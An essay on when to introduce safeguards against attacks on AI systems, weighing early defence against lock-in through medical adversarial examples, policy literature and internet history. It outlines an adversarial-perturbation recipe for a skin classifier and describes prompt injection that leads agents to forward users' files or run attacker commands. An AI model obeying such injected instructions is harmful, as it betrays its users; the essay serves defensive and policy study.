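# When to Build Safeguards Against Attacks on AI Systems: Early Defence and the Risk of Fixing the Wrong Threat Model

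## The question and where it comes from

An adversarial attack is an input that someone designs to make a machine-learning system give a wrong or unwanted output. Early attackers included spammers, who padded their advertisements with innocent text or replaced suspicious words with synonyms until the spam filter let the message through. Researchers first described such inputs formally in 2004 and have since produced them for essentially every type of model they have studied. A safeguard is any protection against these attacks, whether a technical defence built into a system or a rule that requires one.

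People who want AI systems to have safeguards still disagree about when to introduce them. Some would add them early, before attackers appear and designs settle. Others would wait until real attacks show what needs protecting, because a defence against the wrong attack costs money and may be hard to remove. A middle group favours reversible safeguards, which engineers or lawmakers can easily change or remove if they have misjudged the threat.

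### The 2019 article

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) set out this problem in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, published in *Science*. They argued that American health care was a plausible place for adversarial attacks to start happening outside the laboratory, because insurers were handing payment decisions to algorithms and doctors stood to gain or lose money depending on the results.

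Their best-known example is a photograph of a mole. A neural network (a model that learns to classify images from labelled examples) correctly rated the mole benign with more than 99% confidence. The researchers then added a pattern that looks like random static, too faint for people to see in the combined picture. The network rated the new picture malignant with 100% confidence.

The static was anything but random. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, give the recipe. Take the image $x$ and its true label $y$. For each pixel, work out whether a slightly higher or lower value would increase the model's error $L$, and nudge the pixel that way. If a pixel has strayed too far from its original value, pull it back to the limit. Repeat 20 times. In symbols:

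$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is the model's learned parameters, $S$ is the set of permitted changes, and $\Pi$ is the projection back into that set. The small number $\epsilon$ (0.02 in their tests) keeps the changes too small for a person to notice. Their skin classifier labelled 87.6% of ordinary test images correctly and none of the altered ones. They had built it from public data and modelled it on published systems, so the result concerns a type of model rather than a product that any hospital was using.

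The doctor in the billing example needs no software to change the insurer's decision. American doctors get paid by sending insurers codes for diagnoses and treatments, and insurers check the codes with automated systems that increasingly rely on machine learning. The Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised on its website against submitting the code for metabolic syndrome when the patient also has obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse that combination. It recommended submitting codes for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as hypertension, instead. A doctor who follows this advice omits an accurate code but submits no false ones, and gets approval for a claim that would probably have been denied.

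Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, calls that an attack because researchers had gone back to defining adversarial attacks by the intent behind the input, whatever technique produced it, though he concedes that this one is technically "fairly boring". He also says the mole case was hypothetical, since he could find no insurer or regulator that used image classifiers to approve anything. Anyone deciding what to defend against in 2019 would therefore have had to choose between a vivid attack shown only in the laboratory and a dull one that was already ordinary practice.

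Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues then ask whether to deal with the problem now, while medical AI is new and uncertain, or later, when the algorithms and the protocols for using them have settled. They write that acting now would, at best, give health care more resilient systems and procedures. At worst, it would lock everyone into inaccurate threat models and unwieldy regulation, stall development, and remove the flexibility needed to confront unforeseen threats. In favour of waiting, they cite the early internet and the procrastination principle. Their co-author Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard Law School coined that term for leaving problems unsolved in a system's design until they arise and others can solve them.

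They rejected one kind of early action, which was to keep vulnerable algorithms out of use until someone made them adequately resilient. They thought this might do more harm than good, since the algorithms could improve care for millions of patients and adequate resilience was not close. A defender has to secure a system against every conceivable attack, while an attacker only has to beat the existing defences. The general-purpose defences of the time also reduced accuracy, which in a cancer test can mean missed cancers. They proposed more modest steps, such as storing a digital fingerprint of each image when it is captured.

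### A threat model written out

The question depends largely on what "inaccurate threat models" means. A threat model describes who may attack, what they want, what they can do and what must be protected. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly organises its catalogue of attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Suppose an insurer pays to have a mole removed only if a classifier labels a photograph of it malignant. A first threat model might read as follows.

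- Attacker: a dermatologist who earns a fee for every removal.
- Goal: a "malignant" result for benign moles, so that the insurer pays.
- Means: submitting a photograph of some other patient's melanoma. The dermatologist cannot touch the classifier or the insurer's computers.
- Asset: the insurer's money, and the health of patients who would otherwise undergo surgery they do not need.

A sensible defence against this is to have software compare each new photograph with earlier ones of the same patient, and search past submissions for a mole that has already appeared under another name. This is possible because skin photographs, like X-rays and retinal images, are often as distinctive to a person as a fingerprint.

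The dermatologist could instead photograph the right patient and add the calculated static. The identity check would pass the image, because the static need not disturb the features that identify the patient. The insurer would still be paying for a check that is useless against this attacker. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence it has to defeat. Finlayson and colleagues expected this progression from swapped photographs to altered ones as insurers tightened their checks. A fingerprint of the image taken at capture would expose the alteration, but it would miss a patterned sticker on the camera lens, because the camera would record the corrupted picture as the original.

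The preprint reports tests relevant to the sticker, in which a printed-looking patch, pasted digitally into the test images, reduced the skin classifier's accuracy to zero. Unlike the static, the patch is visible, so the attack works only if nobody looks at the photographs. Whether it belongs in the threat model therefore depends partly on the clinic's staffing.

Attackers may also not know the details of the model they face. When Finlayson and colleagues computed the static on a separately trained copy instead of the target itself, the skin classifier still got 37.9% of images right. Keeping the model secret would therefore give some protection against static, but almost none against the patch, which left accuracy at 1.37% under the same condition. The attacker may also be someone other than the doctor. The preprint describes an insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier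 confirms a certain disease, and that adds noise to mildly positive images to reduce the number of operations. In that case, the attacker controls every check that the insurer runs.

Each of these threat models is reasonable, and choosing the wrong one would matter little if the insurer could replace its check within a month. The mistake becomes serious when there is lock-in, meaning that a design or rule is hard to change even after people know it is wrong. As recently as 2013, for example, most hospitals were recording diagnoses with a code list published in 1978, according to the same preprint, although a revision had been available since 1990. By one estimate, the conversion cost major health centres up to $20 million each and took up to 15 years.

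That history supports both sides, because a hospital that cannot easily change its software will have as much trouble adding a good safeguard later as removing a bad one.

### Building a defence and requiring one

The debate often merges engineers' decision about when to build a defence with lawmakers' decision about when to require one. The 2019 article does this when it describes the stakes. Its best case is about resilient systems and procedures, which engineers and hospitals could produce on their own, while much of its worst case is about regulatory structures.

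A developer who builds a defence chooses it for one system, knows roughly who uses that system, and can often replace a failed filter in the next release. A legal requirement binds everyone it covers, including firms that face quite different attackers, and only the legislature or regulator can correct it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review prepared with help from more than 100 experts, notes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, whereas major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

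So it is coherent to want early defences and late laws. The reverse is coherent too, since a legislature could require companies to report attacks long before anyone knows which defence works, and leave the choice of defence open. Financial incentives make the two decisions hard to separate. Bengio and colleagues point out that the price of developing an AI product does not include the harm it does to outsiders, and that a firm which spends heavily on reducing risk may lose ground to faster competitors. Where that holds, leaving early defence to engineers may mean that nobody builds it, and the case for an early defence becomes a case for an early rule. How often it holds for attacks in particular is less clear, because the losses from some attacks, including the insurer's billing losses, fall on the company that runs the system.

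### The dilemma behind the question

The general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, is older than machine learning. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

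Deployment causes both halves of the problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, explains that the effects of a new technology become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. That same process takes away control over the technology.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge, and who has the power to steer technology. They also note that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, which makes the dilemma hard to apply to attacks on AI. In 2019, the formal study of adversarial attacks was about fifteen years old, but the first autonomous diagnostic system had received US marketing approval only in 2018, and insurers had not begun to rely on image classifiers. Whether 2019 was early or late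 therefore depends on whether one measures by research, regulatory approval, or use by insurers.

Attackers also weaken the assumption that waiting produces useful knowledge. A pollutant's chemistry stays the same after a regulator publishes a limit, so earlier research on it remains useful, but an attacker can study a defence and change methods. Defenders still learn something by waiting, though some of what they learn will be about attacks that later attackers no longer use.

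Collingridge offered remedies for the dilemma. Those listed by Genus and Stirling include keeping options open and choosing technologies that still work tolerably when people have made mistakes about them. Later writers have used the dilemma in more partisan ways. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, use it to argue for legislating on AI before harmful systems become entrenched, and they present the European Union's AI Act as a law that acts early while leaving room for supervised experiments. They contrast this with the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which opposed heavy bureaucracy on the ground that the technology was still at an early stage. Both sides agree that it is early but draw opposite conclusions. The dilemma doesn't settle the disagreement, because it identifies drawbacks to both acting early and waiting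 without establishing which are worse.

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem as governments face it today. AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench ineffective interventions if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The dilemma is still central to the executive summary of the report's 2026 edition, which deliberately recommends no policy.

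Collingridge feared that the technology would become too entrenched to change. The evidence dilemma is similar, but there, as in the worst case of the 2019 article, the safeguard itself may become entrenched. Anyone deciding when to act has to weigh these two risks against each other.

Developers commonly make models more robust by training them on examples of attacks. Bengio and colleagues observe that this training requires specific examples of the failure it targets. Developers therefore cannot build this defence until someone discovers the attack, though that person may be a friendly tester.

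### From images to agents

The systems discussed in the 2019 paper classified images, notes or lists of codes. Much of the present worry is about large language models, which read and produce text, and agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools as well as answer questions. An agent may read a user's email, search the web, edit files and send payments.

The characteristic attack on these systems is prompt injection, in which a language model reads instructions hidden in text and follows them against its user's wishes. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and a line on the page tells the agent to forward the user's files to a stranger. Researchers call the attack indirect when the instructions are in material the agent consults, and direct when the attacker types them into the system. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues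 with an early demonstration in 2023 and attributes the weakness to a blurred boundary between data and instructions. The web page has no authority to direct the agent, but its text can influence the agent's behaviour as if it did. *NetInjectBench* (2026) examines the problem in computer network management, where malicious instructions may appear in a support ticket or a log file.

As a threat model, this differs greatly from the mole example, where the attacker was a dermatologist with a place in the chain between camera and insurer. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker is an outsider who knows nothing of the model's internals, has no access to the conversation between user and agent, and needs only to put content somewhere the agent will look. The asset at risk is also larger, since it includes everything the agent can reach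 with its tools rather than a single payment decision. The survey describes a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, through which text in a project's files could make the agent run commands the attacker chose during routine work.

Current models resist most individual attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The participants could see the whole conversation, which real attackers usually cannot, so these rates may overstate the danger of a single attempt. But an attacker who can post text on the web has little reason to make only one attempt.

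The official catalogues have had to add new kinds of attack. In the OECD's summary of the NIST taxonomy, the section on predictive AI covers evasion (as in the mole example), poisoning of training data, and breaches of privacy, while the section on generative AI includes prompt injection and the security of agents. A presentation by Apostol Vassilev lists the last two among the updates in the 2025 edition.

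An identity check and a fingerprint, the checks that might have caught the dermatologist, would both pass the hostile web page, because it comes from its real owner and nobody has altered it since publication. A 2019 rule requiring fingerprints for medical images would still protect photographs of moles today, but not a hospital agent that reads incoming referral letters. The rule would become a case of lock-in if hospitals could not get it changed and had to keep spending on fingerprints when the money would do more good protecting the agent.

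## The case for building defences early

People who favour early safeguards accept that the hospital may end up with the wrong one, but they think waiting usually turns out worse. Evidence of a threat may never appear unless someone looks for it, or it may appear too late to act on. The cost of protection stays hidden until someone starts paying it, and some defences take years to build. These arguments rest on different premises, so a reader can reject one and keep the others. Some give engineers a reason to build a defence, while others only give lawmakers a reason to demand information.

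### Evidence that nobody collects

An insurer with no record of attacks on its classifier can infer very little from that unless it knows how often it would notice one. When a dermatologist fools the classifier, the paid claim looks ordinary. Even if a laboratory later finds the mole harmless, the insurer will probably attribute the payment to a normal classifier error. If the insurer has a 1% chance of recognising each such fraud, independently of the others, there is a $0.99^{100}$ chance, about 37%, that it will recognise none of a hundred.

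Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make a similar but broader argument about law in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that the available evidence is a skewed sample of the risks, and that the people who hold the missing evidence often have reasons to withhold it. If both are true, a legislature that insists on strong evidence before acting will keep overlooking the same sorts of risk, however long it waits.

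"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" describes six biases in the evidence about AI risks. Companies choose what to disclose. When users found in 2023 that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, Microsoft patched the problem and never published a report on its causes. Researchers study what they can measure, so they know more about a model's open insults than about its subtler prejudices. Harms without precedent produce no data until the first one happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped lead people to neglect safety warnings. The other three biases concern the researchers themselves. AI researchers come from a narrow range of countries and backgrounds, their most influential papers mostly emphasize performance, and many of them work for, or take money from, the companies that regulation would affect.

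Not all of this applies to attacks on AI. It is unusually easy to measure whether an attack works, as the public prompt-injection competition showed. It is much harder to find out how often anyone uses the attack on a real insurer or hospital, and usually only the victim can try. Victims and developers may prefer not to write down what they learn. Casper and colleagues quote common legal advice that warns companies not to record dangers in documents, because an opposing lawyer could use those documents in court. They conclude that companies will tend to suppress such records until the law requires them.

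The best-known support for building defences early comes from history. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic measures. Casper and colleagues print these statements beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress criticised a California AI bill for its emphasis on hypothetical risks, and ask readers to guess which is which.

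The resemblance is real, but less follows from it than the exercise suggests. By 1965 researchers had already documented what smoking does, and the US Surgeon General had reported the year before that it causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing existing evidence. Lawmakers can learn from this that a company with money at stake may call for more research in bad faith, and that such a call doesn't mean the question is still open, but not whether a particular attack on AI will ever hurt anyone. A person who says "we need more evidence" about an attack that has only happened in a laboratory may be right. The precedents were also selected from dangers that turned out to be real, which leaves out the scares that legislators were wise to ignore.

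Climate change and the ozone hole are a closer comparison. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who describe how scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, which prompted people to look for it. Those scientists could work from physics and chemistry, but anyone predicting attacks on AI systems has to guess what people will choose to do.

Casper and colleagues make more modest recommendations than the tobacco comparison might suggest. They separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They concede that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. They draw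 the opposite conclusion about process rules, because these rules produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include outside risk assessments, incident reports and a duty to document security measures. When they compared six countries and the European Union in February 2025, they gave only the EU full marks for that last duty.

Scholars who call for evidence-based AI policy want much the same, though they are supposedly on the opposite side. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) is an interview with Rishi Bommasani, lead author of a paper that 20 researchers published in *Science* that July. The researchers ask governments to speed up the production of evidence so that a shortage of it doesn't paralyse policymaking. Under their proposals, companies would disclose more about how they reduce risks, outsiders would test models before release,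 and the law would protect researchers who test in good faith. Bommasani also acknowledges that people have used the demand for evidence to obstruct governance.

Casper and colleagues had criticised an earlier text by 17 of the same scholars, partly because they found its milestones too vague to act on. The two groups still disagree about the standard for what the earlier text called "highly committal" policy, which the 17 scholars wanted to rest on strong evidence. A law requiring every insurer to install one particular defence would be highly committal, while requiring insurers to report suspected attacks would be much less so, and both groups could support that requirement early.

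This argument therefore gives lawmakers a good reason to require reports and tests soon, but a much weaker reason to require a defence. Reporting is still a burden. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of what they propose, which is a fair answer for OpenAI or Google DeepMind but would be less convincing to a small clinic that had to report every odd photograph.

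### When the evidence comes too late

Even if the reports do come in, lawmakers may by then be unable to do much with them, as Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. They treat AI as part of a complex system, one with many parts whose interactions make the behaviour of the whole hard to predict, such as a financial market or a power grid. In such systems a small failure can cascade. For example, a power cut can bring down internet connections that the grid needs, causing further power cuts.

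Kolt and colleagues give the example of a vulnerability in an automated stock-trading tool that many firms use. To prevent large losses, regulators may have to act before the full harm appears, and their measures have to work across a very large number of firms at once. Attacks on AI can spread in a similar way. Kolt and colleagues point out that a weakness to one adversarial attack may appear wherever developers reuse the same model, and in other models with a similar architecture. The static in the mole example carried over from a copy of the classifier to the original.

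They compare the regulator's position to that of officials early in a pandemic. Closing a border does the most good before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. So the case for intervening can weaken even as the evidence gets stronger.

The argument also contains a claim about costs. Suppose attackers have compromised $N_0$ firms, each firm loses an amount $h$, and the number of compromised firms grows by a factor $r$ every week. A regulator who waits $k$ weeks faces a loss of about

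$$h N_0 r^k$$

while a precaution costing $c$ a week would have cost $ck$ over the same period. With ten firms at the start and a number that doubles weekly, eight weeks of waiting produces 2,560 compromised firms. Eight weeks of precaution costs only eight times as much as one. Kolt and colleagues give no figures of this kind, but they describe the costs of delay in such systems as often multiplicative, and the costs of early action as often "linear and additive".

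The precautionary principle is the legal doctrine that lets regulators act before anyone has conclusively established a risk. A standard objection is that it fails a cost-benefit test because it gives up the gains from new technology. Kolt and colleagues reply that the cost-benefit test may favour precaution when the harm spreads fast enough. They would let regulators tighten a safety standard based on interim results from a test for dangerous capabilities. To do that, regulators need staff and powers in place beforehand.

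The arithmetic holds only if the harm keeps growing until someone intervenes from outside. If one vendor hosts the trading tool, it can repair the tool for every customer in a single release, through the same connections that spread the problem. Nobody can stop a pandemic that way, so the comparison fits better when thousands of firms run their own copies and update them when they choose.

The case for early defence also depends on the precaution working. Closing a border slows any disease that travellers carry, but a filter trained to catch faint static does not protect against a sticker on the camera lens. If the firms build for the wrong threat model, they pay $ck$ and still suffer the full $hN_0r^k$.

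The downsides of acting early may not grow linearly either. If a law requires the same filter in every trading tool, an attacker who learns to beat it in one tool can beat it in all of them. Firms will also build other software around the filter, so removing it will get more expensive each year. Kolt and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They want rules that adapt to new information, and they expect the EU's AI Act to be hard to amend, although it contains procedures for changing some of its provisions.

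They limit their argument by making it depend on how closely an AI system is connected to others. A system that works in a closed setting probably poses less severe risks, and they leave it to later work to decide how much risk should trigger intervention in a given field. By that test, their case is weak for one insurer's mole classifier and much stronger for an agent that thousands of companies use to read email and send payments. Even for the agent, the case is stronger for measures that help against many attacks, such as a way to suspend its access to payments, than for a filter that stops only one.

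### Costs left out of the comparison

In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* (2019), the writer Tom Slee answered the *Science* article within five months of its publication. He thought it recommended procrastination, which would mislead the people buying medical AI. He points out that doctors and insurers want different results from the same system. Each side will try to influence the result, so somebody will eventually have to pay for checks and supervision. A hospital that deploys the system without estimating those costs is "building in debt", and the system will look cheaper than it is until the costs come due.

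Slee predicts buyer's remorse. In an example with invented numbers, a doctor reads a photograph for $30 and a classifier does it for $12, so the insurer expects to save $18. Protection against tampering, an appeals procedure and regular audits later add $20 per photograph. The classifier now costs $32, which is $2 more than the doctor. By then, the doctors who used to read the photographs may have taken other work.

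Some of the missing costs may never fall on the buyer or the developer. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that proposes a national programme for AI security, gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in an AI system for use in a future war. The backdoor does not reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer could count its own costs accurately and still spend too little on security. This strengthens Slee's point, though it also makes the problem one for the government to solve rather than the hospital's purchasing department.

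The debt metaphor is imperfect because borrowers know they will have to repay, whereas many conceivable attacks never become common. An insurer that paid for protection against altered photographs in 2019 would have been guarding a kind of system that Finlayson could not find any insurer using. If one in ten feared attacks materialises, a buyer who waits pays for one defence instead of ten. Whether waiting saves money depends on the damage done in the meantime and on how much more a late defence costs. Slee's comparison can also mislead in the other direction if it includes every possible cost of the machine but leaves out the patients who would otherwise wait months for a doctor.

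Slee wants institutions to acknowledge everyone's incentives and estimate the true cost before they buy, which is less than asking them to build defences early. The insurer could do what he asks without building anything, by writing "$5 to $25 per photograph, for protection we have not yet chosen" into its budget.

Slee also gives a reason to be careful about building too soon. Staff often craft an input so that an automated system will correct a mistake, which Slee calls a workaround. The legal scholar Jennifer Raso found that welfare caseworkers in Ontario had learned to enter their clients' data in ways that brought the software's decisions closer to the caseworkers' own reading of the clients' needs and the law. When nobody knows the right answer in an individual case, a workaround looks the same as an attack, so a defence that blocks attacks will also block workarounds. Slee objects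 to image fingerprints partly for this reason. An insurer that wants an honest comparison would have to count the errors that doctors can no longer work around among the harms of the defence.

### Defences that take years to build

A defence that takes $L$ years to build is ready in time only if the warning comes at least $L$ years before the attack. $L$ may be a few weeks for a text filter, but it is years for a secure data centre. People who wait for the first serious incident before building one will go without its protection until it is finished.

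The most thorough work on such lead times concerns the theft of a model's weights, its learned parameters. Theft makes a later adversarial attack easier, because the thief can design it on the model itself instead of an imperfect copy.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, drew on interviews with more than 30 experts and described five levels of security. Level 3 would probably stop criminal syndicates and dishonest employees. Level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Its requirements include eight independent layers of security and keeping weights that are not in production use on a network with no outside connection. RAND judged Level 5 impossible at the time and warned that some of the work might take years. It advised any organisation that had to move up several levels quickly to begin the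 slow measures alongside the easy ones. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported an estimate of five years for some of the slow measures, including hardware that prevents decrypted weights from leaving it.

Little has changed since. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably still take years. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is trying to prepare for this work. In *Security*, a 2025 talk on data centres and model weights, its co-leader Thiergart said the group wanted American AI companies to have the option of Level 5 within three years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026 by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, gives 2028 or 2029 as the target.

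This first draft is devoted to requirements with long lead times, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting, because companies cannot retrofit these at short notice. For example, chip manufacturers need years to develop a security feature, and an AI company that asks for one after the design stage is too late to influence the design.

The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach Level 5 within six months of deciding to, but does not ask them to operate at that level now. This means spending money today to cut $L$ from several years to half a year. IFP makes a similar proposal to the US government and argues that developing the tools need not slow AI down, since nobody has to use all of them immediately. Preparing in this way answers much of the worry about premature defences, but it is still expensive, because IFP expects full-scale secure data centres to cost tens of billions of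 dollars.

A long lead time also makes a mistake harder to correct, and the design of a secure building depends on the threat model. Thiergart and colleagues adapt the US government's construction standard for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The parts that apply depend on whether the company fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research ideas. The company has to decide this before construction starts. Their draft would also keep each secure store of weights in a single building and restrict how much data can leave it, which may rule out training one model across several distant sites.

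Guarding only model weights may be too narrow. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the know-how behind AI systems, which people carry in their heads and can pass on in a brief conversation. Securing the weights does little to protect this know-how. The experts in the 2024 study disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought Level 3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

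There is also some doubt about the lead times. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* claims that builders could start today on a Level 5 facility for running trained models, using proven technology. Users would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. If the claim is right, part of the delay comes from companies wanting Level 5 security without changing how they work. Construction would still take time, so the claim weakens the argument for starting early but does not defeat it.

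The argument for building early is weakest for adversarial inputs. Thiergart and colleagues require companies to hold outside data in an isolated area until software and human reviewers have checked it for attacks. They admit that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem and that the best current measures fail against sophisticated attackers. A company can build the isolated area early and pay for the research, but it can't build a reliable detector until someone works out how. Developers do know how to build some filters for prompt injection, but these take far less time than a vault, so the years needed to build a vault are no reason to start on the filters early.

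## The case for waiting

If a filter takes only a few weeks to build, an engineer can wait until somebody needs it, and by then may know which attack it has to stop. People who favour waiting apply the same reasoning to whole systems, and then to law. Their engineering argument comes from computer networks, whose designers had to decide how much protection to build in before anyone knew what the networks would carry.

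### Checks at the ends

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) begins with the example of copying a file from computer A to computer B without damaging it. A program on A reads the file from disk and sends it over the network in small packets, and a program on B writes it to B's disk. Either disk may be faulty, the software may copy the data incorrectly, a memory chip may fail briefly, the network may lose or change a packet, or either computer may crash partway through.

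Even if the network were perfectly reliable, the two programs would still have to guard against all the other failures. They can do this with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents and stored with it. After the transfer, B reads its copy back from disk, recalculates the checksum and sends the result to A. If it doesn't match the stored checksum, the transfer starts again. This check catches an error wherever it happened, so a perfect network would avoid some repeat attempts but wouldn't make the final copy more accurate.

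Saltzer and colleagues call this reasoning the end-to-end argument. Some functions work completely and correctly only with the help of the programs at the two ends, so designers cannot provide them inside the network alone. A partial version in the network may still be worth having for speed. If a network loses one packet in a hundred, a file of 500 packets has a $0.99^{500}$ chance of arriving whole, about 0.7%, and programs that resend the whole file after each failure would need roughly 150 attempts on average. A simple improvement to the network would be worth the effort even if it still lost some packets.

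Partial protection can also give people false confidence. One network at MIT checked every packet on each hop between gateways, the computers that link local networks, so programmers assumed their files were safe. But the check did not cover data while it was inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes, which corrupted some of an operating system's source files. The files' owners had to compare them with old listings by hand to find the errors.

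The 1984 paper is mainly about where to put a function, but it bears on timing because people often design a network before they know its uses, and features meant to help may hinder some of those uses. On a phone call, delaying speech to resend a damaged packet does more harm than a brief crackle, since the listener can ask the speaker to repeat the sentence. For a recorded message, accuracy matters much more than a short delay. Designers who had insisted on perfect delivery for the sake of files would have made phone calls worse.

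### From where to when

In chapter 2 of *The Future of the Internet*, Zittrain (2008) widened this into the procrastination principle. It assumes that most of a network's problems can wait, so designers who follow it leave out whatever users can handle themselves. For example, the internet's designers built no system for identifying the people on it, and websites that wanted to know who their visitors were added their own accounts and passwords.

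Zittrain contrasts the internet with CompuServe, a commercial online service where outsiders needed the company's approval to offer subscribers anything new. Between 1984 and 1994 CompuServe grew from 100,000 subscribers to almost two million, but its core functions hardly changed. On the internet, Peter Tattam, who worked in the psychology department of the University of Tasmania, wrote a program that connected Windows computers to the network. By the mid-1990s it was the main way Windows users got online.

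Tattam did not need anyone's permission first. "Permissionless innovation" usually means letting people build and release new things without prior approval, and its advocates often cite the internet as their best example. This policy differs slightly from the procrastination principle, which is about what designers leave unfinished. A government could let anyone sell an AI agent without approval and still require sellers to build in a defence.

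We can't infer from one famous success how often open designs succeed. Zittrain also suggests that CompuServe may have kept outsiders' programs away because a badly written or hostile one could have damaged its central computers, which was a sensible worry. The internet's designers did without such precautions because they made a second assumption, which Zittrain calls the "trust-your-neighbor approach": that the people who joined would be competent and would not want to disrupt the network. That was reasonable when the users were largely the researchers who were building it, but nobody can assume it about attackers, who, unlike a faulty gateway, will look for a way around the checksum.

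### Who could fix an AI system later

Procrastination works only if the people at the endpoints can solve the problems the designer left to them. The internet's endpoints were computers whose owners could install new software or write their own. It is less clear who could solve such problems for an AI system.

For the mole classifier, the clinic and the insurer are at the ends. The insurer could have a laboratory examine the moles that surgeons remove, and compare the findings with the classifier's answers. This is close to an end-to-end check, because it would reveal needless operations whether the dermatologist had swapped the photograph, added static or put a sticker on the lens. The image fingerprint covers the picture only on its way to the insurer, so it is more like MIT's check between gateways. The end-to-end argument therefore gives the insurer a reason to start with the laboratory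 and leave the fingerprint for later.

But a surgeon can't reverse the removal of a mole the way a computer can resend a file. The laboratory's findings would come too late for the first patient, though they would help the insurer catch the dermatologist and protect the next one.

The clinic and the insurer also can't repair the classifier if they have bought only the right to submit photographs and receive answers. The classifier's weakness to static lies in its learned parameters, and reducing that weakness would probably mean retraining it, which only the developer can do.

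An agent has more endpoints, including the company that sets it up, the employee who uses it and the bank that carries out its payments. The company can withhold the payment tool or require a person to approve each transfer. These checks work against any hidden instruction that would lead to a payment, whichever web page it came from. They don't stop a hidden instruction from making the agent slant a summary, and they don't make the model any less likely to treat a stranger's text as an instruction from its user.

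Zittrain (2008, ch. 3) describes a similar weakness in the telephone network of the 1970s. AT&T sent control signals down the same line as callers' voices, and a tone of 2,600 hertz indicated that the line was idle. People made free calls by producing that tone with a toy whistle from boxes of Cap'n Crunch cereal. AT&T ran the whole network, so it could move the control signals out of the voice channel. The internet's engineers could not use a similar fix, because people valued the network partly for its ability to deliver new programs along with everything else.

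Agents resemble both networks. A developer can change its model for every customer at once, much as AT&T could change its network. But people want an agent that can read an email and act on it, so the developer can't block all incoming text from influencing what the agent does. Every model in the public prompt-injection competition failed some of the time, which suggests that their developers had not found a reliable way to separate instructions from data. Until one does, much of the protection will come from the companies that deploy agents and decide what those agents may access. That fits the end-to-end argument quite well, but it only works if those companies impose the limits.

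### What openness cost the internet

In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself between computers on the internet. Within a day it had infected an estimated 5 to 10% of the network's 60,000 or so computers. In response, the US Defense Department paid for a centre to collect information about such threats, and engineers urged users to install fixes and programmers to behave ethically. Zittrain writes that this response may now look like "an unwarranted triumph of the principles of procrastination and trust".

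He also doubts that anyone had a better option that was proportionate to the threat as people saw it at the time. The infected machines belonged to many organisations, with no common authority over them. Stopping computers from accepting programs over the network would have made the network much less useful.

The gamble worked for about a decade, and hundreds of millions of people joined the internet with few serious disruptions. Zittrain gives three reasons: hackers disapproved of destructive attacks, professional administrators ran most of the machines, and nobody had found a way to make money from malicious software. By the early 2000s all three had weakened. Incidents reported to the centre roughly doubled each year from 1997 to 2003, and in 2004 it stopped publishing the count. Some of that increase came from the growth of the network, but attacks had also become much faster. In January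 2003 the Slammer worm infected about 120,000 servers, 90% of the type it targeted, within ten minutes. A December 2005 study found that 81% of home computers lacked basic protection such as up-to-date antivirus software.

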